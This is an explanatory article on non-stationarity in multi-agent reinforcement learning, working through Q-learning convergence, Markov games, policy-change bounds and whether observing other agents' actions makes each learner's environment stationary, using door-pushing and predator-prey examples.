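# Non-stationarity in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and when observing the other agents removes it

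## Background: learning agents, Markov games and fixed environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, such as players in a game, cars on a road or robots in a warehouse. Most of the theory for a single agent assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. This assumption fails for each agent when the others are also learning, because their changing behaviour affects how the environment responds to its actions. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. A popular remedy is to let the learner observe what the other agents see and do, but whether this works depends on what is changing.

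### One learner in a fixed environment

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). At each step the agent observes the state and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives its reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, which may be random. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman suggests reading γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

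Suppose the agent knew, for every state and action, how much discounted reward it could expect by taking that action now and behaving optimally ever after. Call this number Q*(s, a). Choosing well would then be trivial, since the agent would only have to take the action with the highest number. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these numbers from experience, without first working out T or R. The agent keeps a table of guesses Q(s, a). Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in s′, it changes one entry:

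Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference the update adds to the entry.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace (their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite). Their set-up also assumes, without listing it as a condition, that the mean reward and the transition probabilities depend only on the state and action, not on time.

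The convergence proof for Q-learning shows why the environment must stay fixed. Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each experience on a card (state, action, reward, next state) and stacking the cards in order. The deck defines a simulated environment. To take action a in state s, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin that comes up heads with probability α. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom collects the initial value estimate. After n steps, the Q-learning table holds exactly the optimal values for this card game. As the deck grows, the game's average rewards and transitions approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach the real ones. This last step works because every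 card is a fair sample of the same environment. If the rules have drifted, the deck mixes samples from different environments, and its averages don't describe any of them.

An agent can keep preferring an action long after its rewards have stopped. Suppose an agent has only one state, ignores future rewards, and sets its learning rate on the nth trial of an action to 1/n, so that each table entry is the average of that action's past rewards. One action gives a reward of 10 on its first 1,000 trials and nothing afterward. After 2,000 trials its entry is 5, a reward it has never given. Another action that always gives 4 will look worse until the first action's 2,500th trial. The agent eventually recovers, but only because the rewards changed once and then stayed the same. With a constant learning rate, it would forget the old rewards faster, but its estimates would keep fluctuating if rewards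 were noisy.

Later proofs took other routes; *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) traces the line from Watkins's outline of 1989 to John Tsitsiklis's use of stochastic approximation, the theory of noisy step-by-step estimation, in 1994. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the result in its modern form, in which Q* is the one table that satisfies

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

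with the sum running over next states s′, and P standing for the transition probabilities. The equation contains one P and one R. Change either and it generally has a different solution, so there is no longer a single table for the learner to approach.

These conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves convergence in some settings where the next step depends on more than the current state and action, provided that long-run averages settle down (an ergodicity assumption). The limit solves an equation of the same form, with some fixed transition probabilities. A learner outside the classical conditions may therefore still converge, but there is no general guarantee that it will, or that the limit describes the best way to behave.

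### Stationary and Markovian

Two properties of the environment have been doing the work so far, and writers on multi-agent learning often run them together. An environment is stationary if its transition and reward probabilities do not change with time. It is Markovian if the next step depends only on the current state and action, and not on earlier history. Either can hold without the other:

- Stationary, not Markovian: a door opens only if the agent also pushed it on the previous step. The rule is the same every day, but "closed door, push" does not settle what happens next.
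- Markovian, not stationary: a push opens the door with a probability that falls from 0.9 on the first day to 0.1 on the hundredth, whatever anyone did before.

The textbook fix for both defects is to add the missing information to the state. Adding the previous action makes the first door Markovian, and adding the date makes the second formally stationary. But if the calendar never restarts, each dated state occurs only once, so the learner has no repeated visits to average over, and the convergence theorem requires infinitely many.

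### Several agents

Littman complained in 1994 that MDP theory leaves no room for a second learner: anyone else in the environment has to be part of the scenery, with fixed behaviour. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, in *Independent learning in stochastic games*, make much the same complaint in a later review. The model that Littman proposed instead was the Markov game, also called a stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953. It keeps the states of an MDP but gives each of n agents its own set of actions. All agents act at once. The list of their actions (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action, and the transition function becomes

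T(s, a₁, …, aₙ, s′)

the probability of reaching s′ when the agents take those actions in s. Each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ, which also takes the whole joint action as input. Nobody's policy appears in T or in Rᵢ. They are as fixed as the rules of chess, however much the players improve.

An MDP has a policy that is at least as good as every other from every state, but many Markov games do not, because how well a policy does depends on the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, always playing paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock, but it loses if the opponent learns to play scissors.

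In a Markov game every agent sees the full state, but real teams seldom do. The usual model for a cooperative team with limited sight is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Amato (2026) defines in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The environment has a hidden state s, and the agents take a joint action. The team receives one shared reward R(s, a₁, …, aₙ), and the state changes according to the transition function T. Each agent then gets its own observation, with probabilities that depend on the joint action and the new state. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that with only one agent the model reduces to a POMDP, the standard model for a single agent that cannot see the full state.

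One observation may fit many states, so an agent does better when its policy depends on its local history, the record of its own past actions and observations. The joint history consists of all agents' local histories. The number of possible policies grows quickly with the number of steps. With two possible observations and two actions, an agent acting for five steps has 31 possible observation histories and more than two billion deterministic policies. Amato warns that some papers say "state" when they mean the agents' combined observations or histories. This matters because a valid argument about a critic that receives the true state may not hold for one that receives the observations, and vice versa.

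### Values, critics and stored experience

Q* is the value of acting optimally. Many algorithms instead estimate the on-policy value, which is the expected discounted reward if all agents keep following their current policies. Even in a stationary MDP with a single agent, the on-policy value changes as the agent changes its policy, while Q* stays fixed. A change in the on-policy value therefore doesn't prove that the environment is non-stationary.

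On-policy values matter most for policy gradient methods. These methods skip the table and give the policy itself adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, runs the current policy, adds up the discounted reward G that followed each action, and shifts the parameters ψ in the direction that makes the action more likely, in proportion to G:

ψ ← ψ + α γᵗ G ∇ log π(a | s)

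Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s, and t is the time step. The updates are noisy because G includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by learning a second function, the critic, alongside the policy, which is called the actor. The critic V estimates expected future reward, and the actor's update replaces G with r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse the step turned out than the critic's estimate. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that the actor will never have.

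In experience replay, the learner stores its past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a buffer and trains repeatedly on random samples from it. Amato explains that deep Q-networks, the neural network version of Q-learning, use replay to stabilize training. Watkins and Dayan had already described the idea as putting used cards back lower in their deck. Replay is harmless in a stationary environment because an old transition is as good a sample of T and R as a new one. If T or R has changed since the transitions were stored, the learner is training on data that no longer represent its environment.

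### What a learner gets to observe

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) draws an early distinction between multi-agent learners based on whose actions they record. An independent learner learns values for its own actions and ignores the other agents, so each of its experiences consists of its own action and the reward. A joint-action learner also sees what the other agents did after they act, and learns a value for each joint action.

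Their simplest example has two agents, A and B, with two actions each. Both receive 10 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. If A is an independent learner and B picks at random, A's estimates for both actions tend to 5. If B then settles on its first action, A's estimates drift towards 10 for the first action and 0 for the second, although the game has not changed. A joint-action learner in A's place would estimate a value for each pair of actions, giving 10, 0, 0 and 10, and these estimates would stay the same when B's behaviour changed.

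Over 100 trials of the experiment, joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat better than independent learners after the same number of rounds. Claus and Boutilier attribute the small difference to how A chooses an action. A still has to guess what B will do, and it bases that guess on how often B has chosen each action so far. When A weights the four fixed numbers by those frequencies, the result is roughly what the independent learner had already estimated.

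(The label has since become loose. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, point out that some papers use "joint-action learner" for a single central learner that controls everybody. Here it keeps its 1998 meaning.)

Methods also differ in when they can use information from the whole team. Under centralised training and execution, one controller receives all of this information and picks the joint action, both during learning and afterwards. This makes the problem a single-agent one again, but ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. Under decentralised training and execution, each agent learns and acts from its own history alone, as independent learners do. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use every agent's observations and actions, often in a simulator, but each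 finished policy must run on its own agent's history. The best-known way to do this with actor-critic methods is to use a centralised critic, which takes in information from all agents during training.

Maisonhaute and colleagues date this mixed arrangement to a 2016 paper by Landon Kraemer and Bikramjit Banerjee. Amato finds the idea much earlier, in planning for Dec-POMDPs in 2002 and in the theory of team decisions in the 1950s, and adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined it. The lack of a definition matters in practice because "centralised" can mean that the learner sees the hidden state, the joint history, the joint action, the other agents' policies, or some mixture of these, and these options are not interchangeable.

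The transition function of a Markov game does not depend on the agents' policies. But the environment as a single agent experiences it, the agent's on-policy values, its best response to the others, and the contents of its replay buffer all depend in some way on the other agents' policies. Which of these change when the other agents learn, and which stop changing once the agent or its critic observes the others' states and actions?

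## How other agents' learning changes the environment one agent faces

In a Markov game, what happens next depends partly on the other agents' actions, but an independent learner has no record of those actions. Its local process is the environment as it appears to the learner, with the other agents included as part of it.

### Averaging over the other agents

Write a₋ᵢ for the list of everybody's actions except agent i's, and π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) for the probability that the others' current policies produce that list in state s. If the agents choose independently, this is the product of their individual probabilities. When agent i takes action aᵢ in s, each possible a₋ᵢ leads to s′ with probability T(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, s′). Agent i doesn't see which one occurred, so the transition probability it experiences is an average, in which each a₋ᵢ counts in proportion to how often the others choose it:

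Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) T(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, s′)

The sum runs over all a₋ᵢ. The expected reward is an average of the same kind:

rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

T and Rᵢ are part of the game and never change, but the weights π₋ᵢ, which the other agents set, change whenever those agents learn something that alters their behaviour. An agent's effective dynamics can therefore become non-stationary while the environment itself stays the same, a point *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes in more general terms.

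If the other agents' policies are fixed and depend only on the current state, then Pᵢ and rᵢ are fixed too, and agent i faces an ordinary MDP with the game's states and agent i's own actions. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) call this the player's induced MDP in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*. Malenfant (2026) proves in *Reinforcing the World's Edge* that for any policy agent i might use, even one with a memory, the induced MDP and the full game give exactly the same probabilities for every sequence of agent i's states and actions, and the same expected return. Q-learning therefore keeps its full convergence guarantee however many other agents there are, as long as none of them changes its policy.

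An agent can face a non-stationary environment even if it isn't learning. If a warehouse robot's policy is frozen but the other robots are still training, the dynamics of its environment will drift.

The condition that the others' policies depend only on the current state is easy to overlook. Suppose a partner always follows the same rule and pushes a door only if agent 1 pushed it on the previous step. The local process is then stationary but not Markovian, even though nobody is learning.

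### A door that needs two agents

Take two agents at a closed door. If both push, it opens with probability 0.9; otherwise it opens with probability 0.1. The partner pushes with probability q. When agent 1 pushes, the averaging formula gives the probability that the door opens:

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

Early in training the partner seldom pushes, say with probability q = 0.2, and agent 1's push succeeds with probability 0.26. Later the partner has learned to push, with q = 0.9, and agent 1's push succeeds with probability 0.82, although the door's mechanism hasn't changed. When agent 1 doesn't push, the door opens with probability 0.1 in both periods, so the drift affects only the action whose result depends on the partner.

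The best action can change along with the probabilities. Suppose an open door gives a reward of 1 and a push subtracts 0.4 for effort. A push raises the chance of opening by 0.8q, which is 0.16 in the early period and 0.72 in the late one, so pushing is worthwhile only in the late period. Maisonhaute and colleagues use "moving target" to mean this change in the best action for an unchanged state.

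Now give agent 1 a replay buffer that holds equal numbers of pushes from the two periods. In random samples from this buffer the door opens 54% of the time, so 0.54 is what agent 1 learns. This is true of neither period. It would be the right figure for a partner that pushes with probability 0.55. More data from the same two periods won't help, because the estimate is already converging, only to the wrong number. A bigger buffer, which is usually an advantage, can make things worse by reaching further back. (There are ways to repair replay, by marking or reweighting old transitions.)

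Pooling the two periods also creates a dependence on history that neither period contains. Suppose the door swings shut after every attempt, agent 1 pushes twice in each episode, and each period supplies half the episodes. Within each period, the two pushes succeed or fail independently. In the pooled record, the second push succeeds 69% of the time after a success and 37% of the time after a failure, because a success makes it more likely that the episode comes from the later period.

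An agent that had to choose one policy for the whole pool should use this. With the effort cost of 0.4, it should push again after a success and give up after a failure, which requires memory. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) make the general point in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that even when an opponent plays a sequence of Markov policies, each of which depends only on the current state, the best response to the whole sequence is in general non-Markov.

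Non-stationarity can mislead researchers who analyse learning agents as well as the agents themselves. In *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) measured transfer entropy between pairs of agents taken from separate training runs. Transfer entropy is how much the past of one series helps to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past already predicts. The agents in each pair had never interacted, so neither had influenced the other. But the behaviour of both drifted, because each had followed the common practice of exploring a lot at first and less later.

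The standard test compares the measured value with values obtained after randomly shuffling the data. Applied to the whole of training, it indicated an influence for 100% of the pairs in a social dilemma (a game in which individual interest conflicts with the group's) and for 99.95% in a coordination game. Papadopoulos and Psannis got the same false alarms from synthetic coin flips with drifting odds and no agents. When they shuffled the data only within short blocks of training time, over which the drift is small, the false alarm rates fell to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the rate such a test is designed to allow.

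### How far the environment can move

The averaging formula also limits how much trouble the other agents can cause. Suppose their policies change from π₋ᵢ to π′₋ᵢ, and compare the new local transition probabilities P′ᵢ with the old ones. Only the weights in the average have changed, so

P′ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) − Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ [ π′₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) − π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) ] T(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, s′)

Take the absolute value of both sides and add up over all next states s′. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. For each a₋ᵢ, the probabilities T add up to 1 over the next states, so T drops out:

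Σ | P′ᵢ − Pᵢ | ≤ Σ | π′₋ᵢ − π₋ᵢ |

The left-hand sum is over next states and the right-hand sum is over the others' possible action lists. The remaining step is to split the right-hand side into one part for each agent. With two partners who choose independently, let p and q be the probabilities of one particular action by each. The probability of the pair is pq, and its change is

p′q′ − pq = p′(q′ − q) + (p′ − p)q

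Add up the absolute values over all pairs of actions. The first term contributes at most Σ | q′ − q |, because the p′ add up to 1, and the second contributes at most Σ | p′ − p | for the same reason. Further partners can be split off one at a time in this way, which gives

Σ | P′ᵢ − Pᵢ | ≤ Σⱼ Σ | π′ⱼ − πⱼ |

where j runs over the other agents. In words, the local transition probabilities move by no more than the summed change in the others' policies, if both are measured as sums of absolute differences.

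Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019) prove the two-agent version of this bound in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, and Yorulmaz and colleagues derive the many-agent version as a step toward a longer result. Malenfant states the bound in terms of total variation distance, which is half the sum of absolute differences, so that formula includes a factor of 2. Malenfant also gives the matching bound for rewards, under which agent i's expected reward changes by at most the largest possible absolute reward times the summed change in policies.

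The door example satisfies the bound. The partner's probability of pushing rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and its probability of not pushing falls from 0.8 to 0.1, a total change of 1.4. When agent 1 pushes, the probability of an open door rises from 0.26 to 0.82 and that of a closed door falls from 0.74 to 0.18, a total change of 1.12. The ratio of the second total to the first is 0.8. Radanovic and colleagues call the largest ratio of this kind an agent's influence on the transitions, which lies between 0 and 1. If a partner's influence is 0, its learning does not change the transition probabilities, however much its policy changes, though it may still change the rewards.

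Because the bound is a sum over agents, many small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a heavier door needs agent 1 and nine partners, and the probability of success is still 0.9 when everyone pushes and 0.1 otherwise. If each partner pushes with probability 0.95, all nine push 63% of the time. If each partner's probability falls to 0.90, all nine push only 39% of the time. Agent 1's success rate drops from 0.60 to 0.41, although no partner has changed by more than five percentage points. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) contains a similar theorem about expected returns, in which the effect of one group's policy changes on the agents outside it depends on the range of those agents' rewards and the sum of the largest policy changes within the group.

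Changes also accumulate over the steps of an episode. In Malenfant's analysis, if the transition probabilities shift by at most 0.01 in total variation at each step, then over 50 steps the probability of any given course of events can shift by up to 0.5. The problem is worse when an agent learns mainly from its successes and those successes are rare. If only one episode in ten succeeds, a shift of 0.01 in the distribution of episodes can change the make-up of the successful ones by up to 0.1. Malenfant shows that this factor of one over the success rate cannot be reduced.

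These bounds all describe worst cases, since the other agents' changes may cancel out or fall on actions that make no difference. They can still be used to measure non-stationarity over a whole training run. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) treats each agent's experience as an MDP that varies with time, with one budget for the total variation in rewards and another for the total variation in transitions. Combined with the policy-change bound, this means that an agent's transition budget need not exceed the total distance that the other agents' policies move during the run.

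How fast the other agents' policies change affects what an agent can learn. Radanovic and colleagues study a learner that knows the rules of the game and sees its partner's policy at the end of every episode. Its regret is the gap between the reward it received and the reward the best single policy would have received over the same episodes. They give algorithms whose average regret tends to zero, provided that the partner's change from one episode to the next is small enough, shrinking as some negative power of the total number of episodes. If the changes don't have to shrink, and assuming that the problem of learning parity with noise is computationally hard, they show that no efficient algorithm can do this in general, even though the learner lacks only advance knowledge of its partner's next policy.

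### When the past matters

So far the local process has changed over time, but at each moment its transition probabilities have depended only on the state and the action. If the partner at the door followed a timetable, with q = 0.2 this month and q = 0.9 next month, agent 1 could know the probabilities from the date. A learning partner's policy depends instead on its experience, which includes agent 1's own past actions.

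Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, describes a loop in which agent A tries to learn about agent B, A's behaviour depends on what it has learned so far, and B can observe that behaviour and may change in response. In the words of the abstract, "the act of learning changes the thing to be learned." Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, reason that the other agents' choices probably depend on the history of play, so that history affects the transition probabilities a single agent faces when it returns to a state.

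The same three researchers had already made this intuition precise. In *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian*, Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011) give formal conditions under which an independent learner's local process depends on history. Take agent i and another learner j. The conditions are as follows:

- Agent j's learning can take different courses that lead to the same state but leave j with different policies there. They call these divergent learning paths.
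- Both courses are reachable, which means that each has some chance of actually happening.
- Agent j's actions affect what agent i observes.

When all three hold, agent i's local process is not Markovian. The averaging formula shows why. If two histories end in the same state s and agent i takes the same action after each, T is the same but the weights differ, because j has learned different things along the way. Since j's actions have visible effects, agent i faces different transition probabilities even though the two situations look identical to it.

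Even with only two Q-learners, one agent's learning can change the transition probabilities the other faces. Suppose every episode starts in the same state, where agent 1's usual action opens a gate if agent 2 takes action A, but not if agent 2 takes action B. Agent 2 values A at 5 and B at 4.2, and always takes the action with the higher estimate. From agent 1's point of view, its usual action therefore opens the gate with probability 1. Then agent 1 explores by trying a different action. The episode ends with no reward for agent 2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 its estimate for A drops to 4.5. This is still higher than its estimate for B, so agent 2 keeps taking A and agent 1 sees no change. Agent 1 explores again in the next episode, and the estimate for A drops to 4.05. Agent 2 now switches to B, so agent 1's usual action opens the gate with probability 0.

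Agent 1 could not have predicted this from the current state and its own action alone. It would also have needed to remember its recent exploratory moves, because one such move leaves the transition probability at 1 but two in a row reduce it to 0. Knowing the time step doesn't help either, since two runs can reach the same step with different numbers of exploratory moves.

The policy-change bound limits the effect of changes in policies, not of changes in the estimates behind them. Agent 2's table entry moved by 0.5 at the first update, which left its policy unchanged, and by 0.45 at the second, which reversed its policy completely. That reversal is a change of 2 in the sum of absolute differences, the largest possible. Learners that always take the action with the highest estimate can change this abruptly whenever two estimates are nearly tied. Policies that shift probability gradually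 are less prone to such jumps. Malenfant shows that for a common type of smooth policy the change per update is at most proportional to the learning rate, and Yorulmaz and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own algorithm.

Laurent and colleagues believed, but had not proved, that their conditions were necessary as well as sufficient. The averaging formula makes this plausible, at least when every agent sees the full state. Suppose that each of the other agents fails one of the conditions. Either its policy in a given state is the same whatever path led there, so its weights don't depend on history, or its actions have no visible effect, so its weights don't matter. The past can then enter the formula only through the date. This is only a sketch, and a full proof would have to deal with partial observation and define a learning path and a visible effect exactly.

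The different kinds of partner compare as follows, from the point of view of an agent that sees the state but not the partner's policy or memory:

| How the partner behaves | Is the local process stationary? | Is it Markovian? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy that depends on the current state | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed policy with a memory, such as copying agent 1's last move | Yes | No |
| Policy that changes on a timetable | No | Yes |
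| Policy that changes with experience | Not in general | Not if the conditions of Laurent and colleagues hold |

Whether agent i faces a Markov decision process (MDP) depends on when the other agents learn. If they freeze their policies during each episode and update only between episodes, as Malenfant assumes, agent i faces an MDP in every episode, and history affects only how the MDP changes from one episode to the next. If they learn during the episode, Malenfant warns that the process agent i faces may not be Markovian in the game's state unless that state is expanded to include what the others have learned.

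An agent that faces pure drift can discard its old data and rely on recent samples, and it will do reasonably well if the drift is slow enough. Under history dependence, however, collecting those samples may itself change the partner's behavior. In the two-learner game, agent 1 destroyed the regularity it was trying to measure just by gathering information.

Matignon and colleagues call this the alter-exploration problem. An exploratory move doesn't mean that an agent has changed its policy, but its teammates can't tell. If they adapt to it too quickly, they create new instability, to which the first agent may adapt in turn. The problem grows with the size of the team. If each of n agents explores with probability ε at every step, the probability that at least one of them is exploring is

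1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each agent explores independently with probability ε = 0.1, at least one agent explores on 19% of steps in a team of two and on 65% in a team of ten. All ten agents therefore follow their current policies on only about 35% of steps.

An independent learner can't tell from the signals it receives why a familiar action has brought an unfamiliar reward. A teammate may have changed its policy or may merely be exploring, or the game itself may be random. Matignon and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with a two-player game in which one pair of actions yields one of two rewards with equal probability, averaging 7. The learner has to work out whether the variation comes from the game or from its partner, because it should average over noise, ignore brief exploration, and adapt to a lasting change. Slower learning is safer in the first two cases but delays adaptation in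 the third.

### Learners that keep disturbing one another

The disturbance sometimes dies out. In the door example, q stops changing once both agents push nearly all the time, and the local process settles down. But there is no general reason to expect this. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), which trains trading agents, describes the risk as cyclic co-adaptation, in which one agent changes its policy to suit the other's, the other changes in response, and so on.

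Papadopoulos and Psannis offer some of the clearest recent evidence on whether such learners settle. They found that the early phase of heavy exploration was a major source of their false alarms, so they discarded that phase, two thirds of every run, and tested whether the rest was stationary. In the social dilemma, 95.7% of the series passed with a single learner, but only 43.7% passed with four. In the coordination game, the figure was 56.8%.

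The comparison within the social dilemma is the most informative because both cases use the same game and exclude the exploration phase, so they differ only in how many agents are learning. Papadopoulos and Psannis describe co-adapting learners as continuously perturbing one another's environment, which fits these results well. Waiting longer didn't reduce false alarms in the coordination game. When they compared windows of equal length from different parts of the runs, the false alarm rate was slightly higher further from the exploration phase. These tests use series of behaviour, not transition probabilities, so they don't directly measure how far each agent's local process moved. But the other agents' behaviour supplies the weights in the averaging formula, and weights that keep changing are a problem for an independent learner.

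Malenfant held one agent's policy fixed and measured how long patterns in its successes lasted while its partner learned. In a small corridor game, a pattern's lifetime was almost exactly inversely proportional to the partner's learning rate. Halving the rate doubled the lifetime, but the pattern still eventually disappeared. This agrees with the theory, as expected for a game simple enough to solve exactly.

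A test with partners trained by REINFORCE is closer to practice but provides weaker evidence. It used Level-Based Foraging, a standard benchmark in which agents must cooperate to collect food. Malenfant tracked the share of successful episodes that used a given route, and treated a fall in this share as a warning of later failures with the partner. On a scale where 1 means that every real failure ranks above every false alarm, this warning scored 0.971, compared with 0.743 for a warning based on falling rewards. However, the test covered only eight pairings, and Malenfant chose this version of the warning after the originally planned version scored only 0.526 on the same data. The result suggests that an agent's surroundings can deteriorate noticeably before its rewards do, but it needs repeating on new pairings.

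## The argument that observing all actions makes the dynamics fixed again

A learner that records the other agents' actions does not need to average over them, so the shifting weights in the averaging formula drop out. The argument is correct as probability theory, but it rests on several premises that are easy to miss.

### The stationarity identity

Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, put the argument in its best-known form. They were introducing a training method with centralised critics, and they named this as a primary motivation for it: if an agent knows everyone's actions, the environment is stationary even as the policies change, because

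P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π′₁, …, π′_N)

for any two sets of policies π and π′. In words, once the state and all the actions are known, it makes no difference to the forecast of the next state which policies produced those actions. For a learner that records only its own action, the same paper notes that the two probabilities generally differ.

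In the door example, the door opens with probability 0.9 if both agents push and 0.1 otherwise. When agent 1 recorded only its own pushes, their success rate rose from 0.26 in the early period to 0.82 in the late one, as the partner's probability of pushing, q, rose from 0.2 to 0.9. If agent 1 also records the partner's action, the probability that the door opens is the same in both periods, 0.9 when both push and 0.1 when agent 1 pushes alone. The value of q affects only how often each case occurs.

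Observing the partner's action also makes the mixed replay buffer usable again. The buffer's 54% success rate was misleading because it averaged over the 55% of pushes that the partner helped with and the 45% that it didn't. When the records are sorted by the partner's action, the old and new ones agree, so pooling them gives more data. The spurious dependence on history also disappears, because a joint push is as likely to work after a failure as after a success.

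### Why the policies cancel

One step of a Markov game has two stages. The agents first choose a joint action a in state s, with some probability π(a | s). The environment then draws the next state from the transition function T(s, a, s′), which has no policy among its inputs. The probability that a and s′ both occur is therefore π(a | s) T(s, a, s′). To get the probability of s′ given that a occurred, divide by the probability of a:

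P(s′ | s, a, π) = π(a | s) T(s, a, s′) / π(a | s) = T(s, a, s′)

The cancellation also works when the other agents have memory. The probability of a given the whole history of play then takes the place of π(a | s) and divides out in the same way. Recording the actions therefore fixes both problems with the local process, making it stationary and Markovian, even if the other agents learn in the middle of an episode. In the gate example, a learner that also records agent 2's action finds that the gate opens with A and stays shut with B, both before and after agent 2's switch.

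The division is possible only if π(a | s) is greater than zero. If the partner stops pushing altogether, a joint push would still work 90% of the time, but the learner will see no new joint pushes. Its old estimate remains valid but doesn't become more accurate. The identity therefore guarantees that the transition probabilities given all agents' actions stay fixed, but not that the learner will get enough samples to estimate them well.

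Nothing in the proof requires the agents to choose independently. Suppose both watch a lamp that lights up at random half the time, and push only when it is lit. Each then pushes on half the steps, always together with the other, and a learner that records only agent 1's pushes sees a success rate of 0.9. Without the lamp, two agents that each push half the time at random would give it a success rate of 0.5. The correlation changes the local process a great deal. It has no effect on the success rate of joint pushes, which is 0.9 either way, because π(a | s) cancels whether or not it is a product of separate probabilities. (The lamp must have no connection with the door's mechanism.)

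### Why the learner needs both the state and the actions

A learner might see the complete state of the warehouse, including the partner's position and battery level, but not the partner's current move. Its pushes would still succeed with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Seeing the state would be enough only if the state determined the partner's move, but a partner that is learning changes how it responds to a given state.

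Recording the actions without the state fails for a different reason. Suppose the warehouse has an oiled door, which opens on 90% of joint pushes, and a rusty one, which opens on 30%. The learner logs both agents' pushes but not which door they were at. Early in training, the team makes 80% of its attempts at the oiled door, so joint pushes succeed 78% of the time. Later, the team finds better things behind the rusty door and makes 80% of its attempts there. The success rate falls to 42%, although neither door has changed. The agents' policies determine how often each situation comes up, so if the record omits the situation, the measured success rate still depends on those policies.

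### Hunters that watch each other

The idea that learners should observe one another is much older than the 2017 identity. Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with Q-learning hunters that chase randomly moving prey on a grid. Each hunter can move up, down, left or right, and sees only a limited area around itself. Its state is the relative position of the nearest prey in view. It receives a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every other move.

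Tan first gave a single hunter a scout, which moved at random, could not catch prey, and reported its action and what it saw at every step. The hunter used these reports when it could see no prey itself. With the scout, it caught prey in fewer steps, and the advantage grew as the scout's field of view widened. Tan then let two hunters scout for each other. With the widest view, they beat two independent hunters both during training and afterwards. But too little extra information can interfere with learning. With the narrowest view, the pair did worse than independent hunters in training and no better afterwards, because the scouting hunter lost sight of the prey before its partner could learn to catch up.

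In the experiment closest to this question, two hunters could capture a prey only if both were in its cell or next to it. Independent hunters learned to head straight for the nearest prey. This worked only when both happened to chase the same one, and their performance kept fluctuating. When Tan added the partner's relative position to each hunter's state, the hunters learned more slowly at first but soon overtook the independent ones. Hunters that also shared what they saw learned even more slowly at first but performed best by the end of runs of up to 10,000 trials.

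Learning starts slowly because the table is bigger. A hunter that sees four cells in every direction can see the prey in any of 81 positions or not at all, which makes 82 states. If it also tracks its partner this way, it has 82 × 82 = 6,724 states.

Tan's result is often a natural place to begin the history of this argument, but it supports the argument only in part. The hunters saw where their partner was, not which way it was about to move, so they had the state without the current action, and their local process could still drift as the partner learned. They also used the extra information while hunting, not just while learning. A hunter that can see its partner can choose a better move even if nobody's policy ever changes, so the improvement may have had little to do with stationarity. Tan's own explanation is of this kind: an independent hunter can't tell a nearby partner from a distant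 one. (The published learning curves for the joint task are also "typical runs", not averages over many.)

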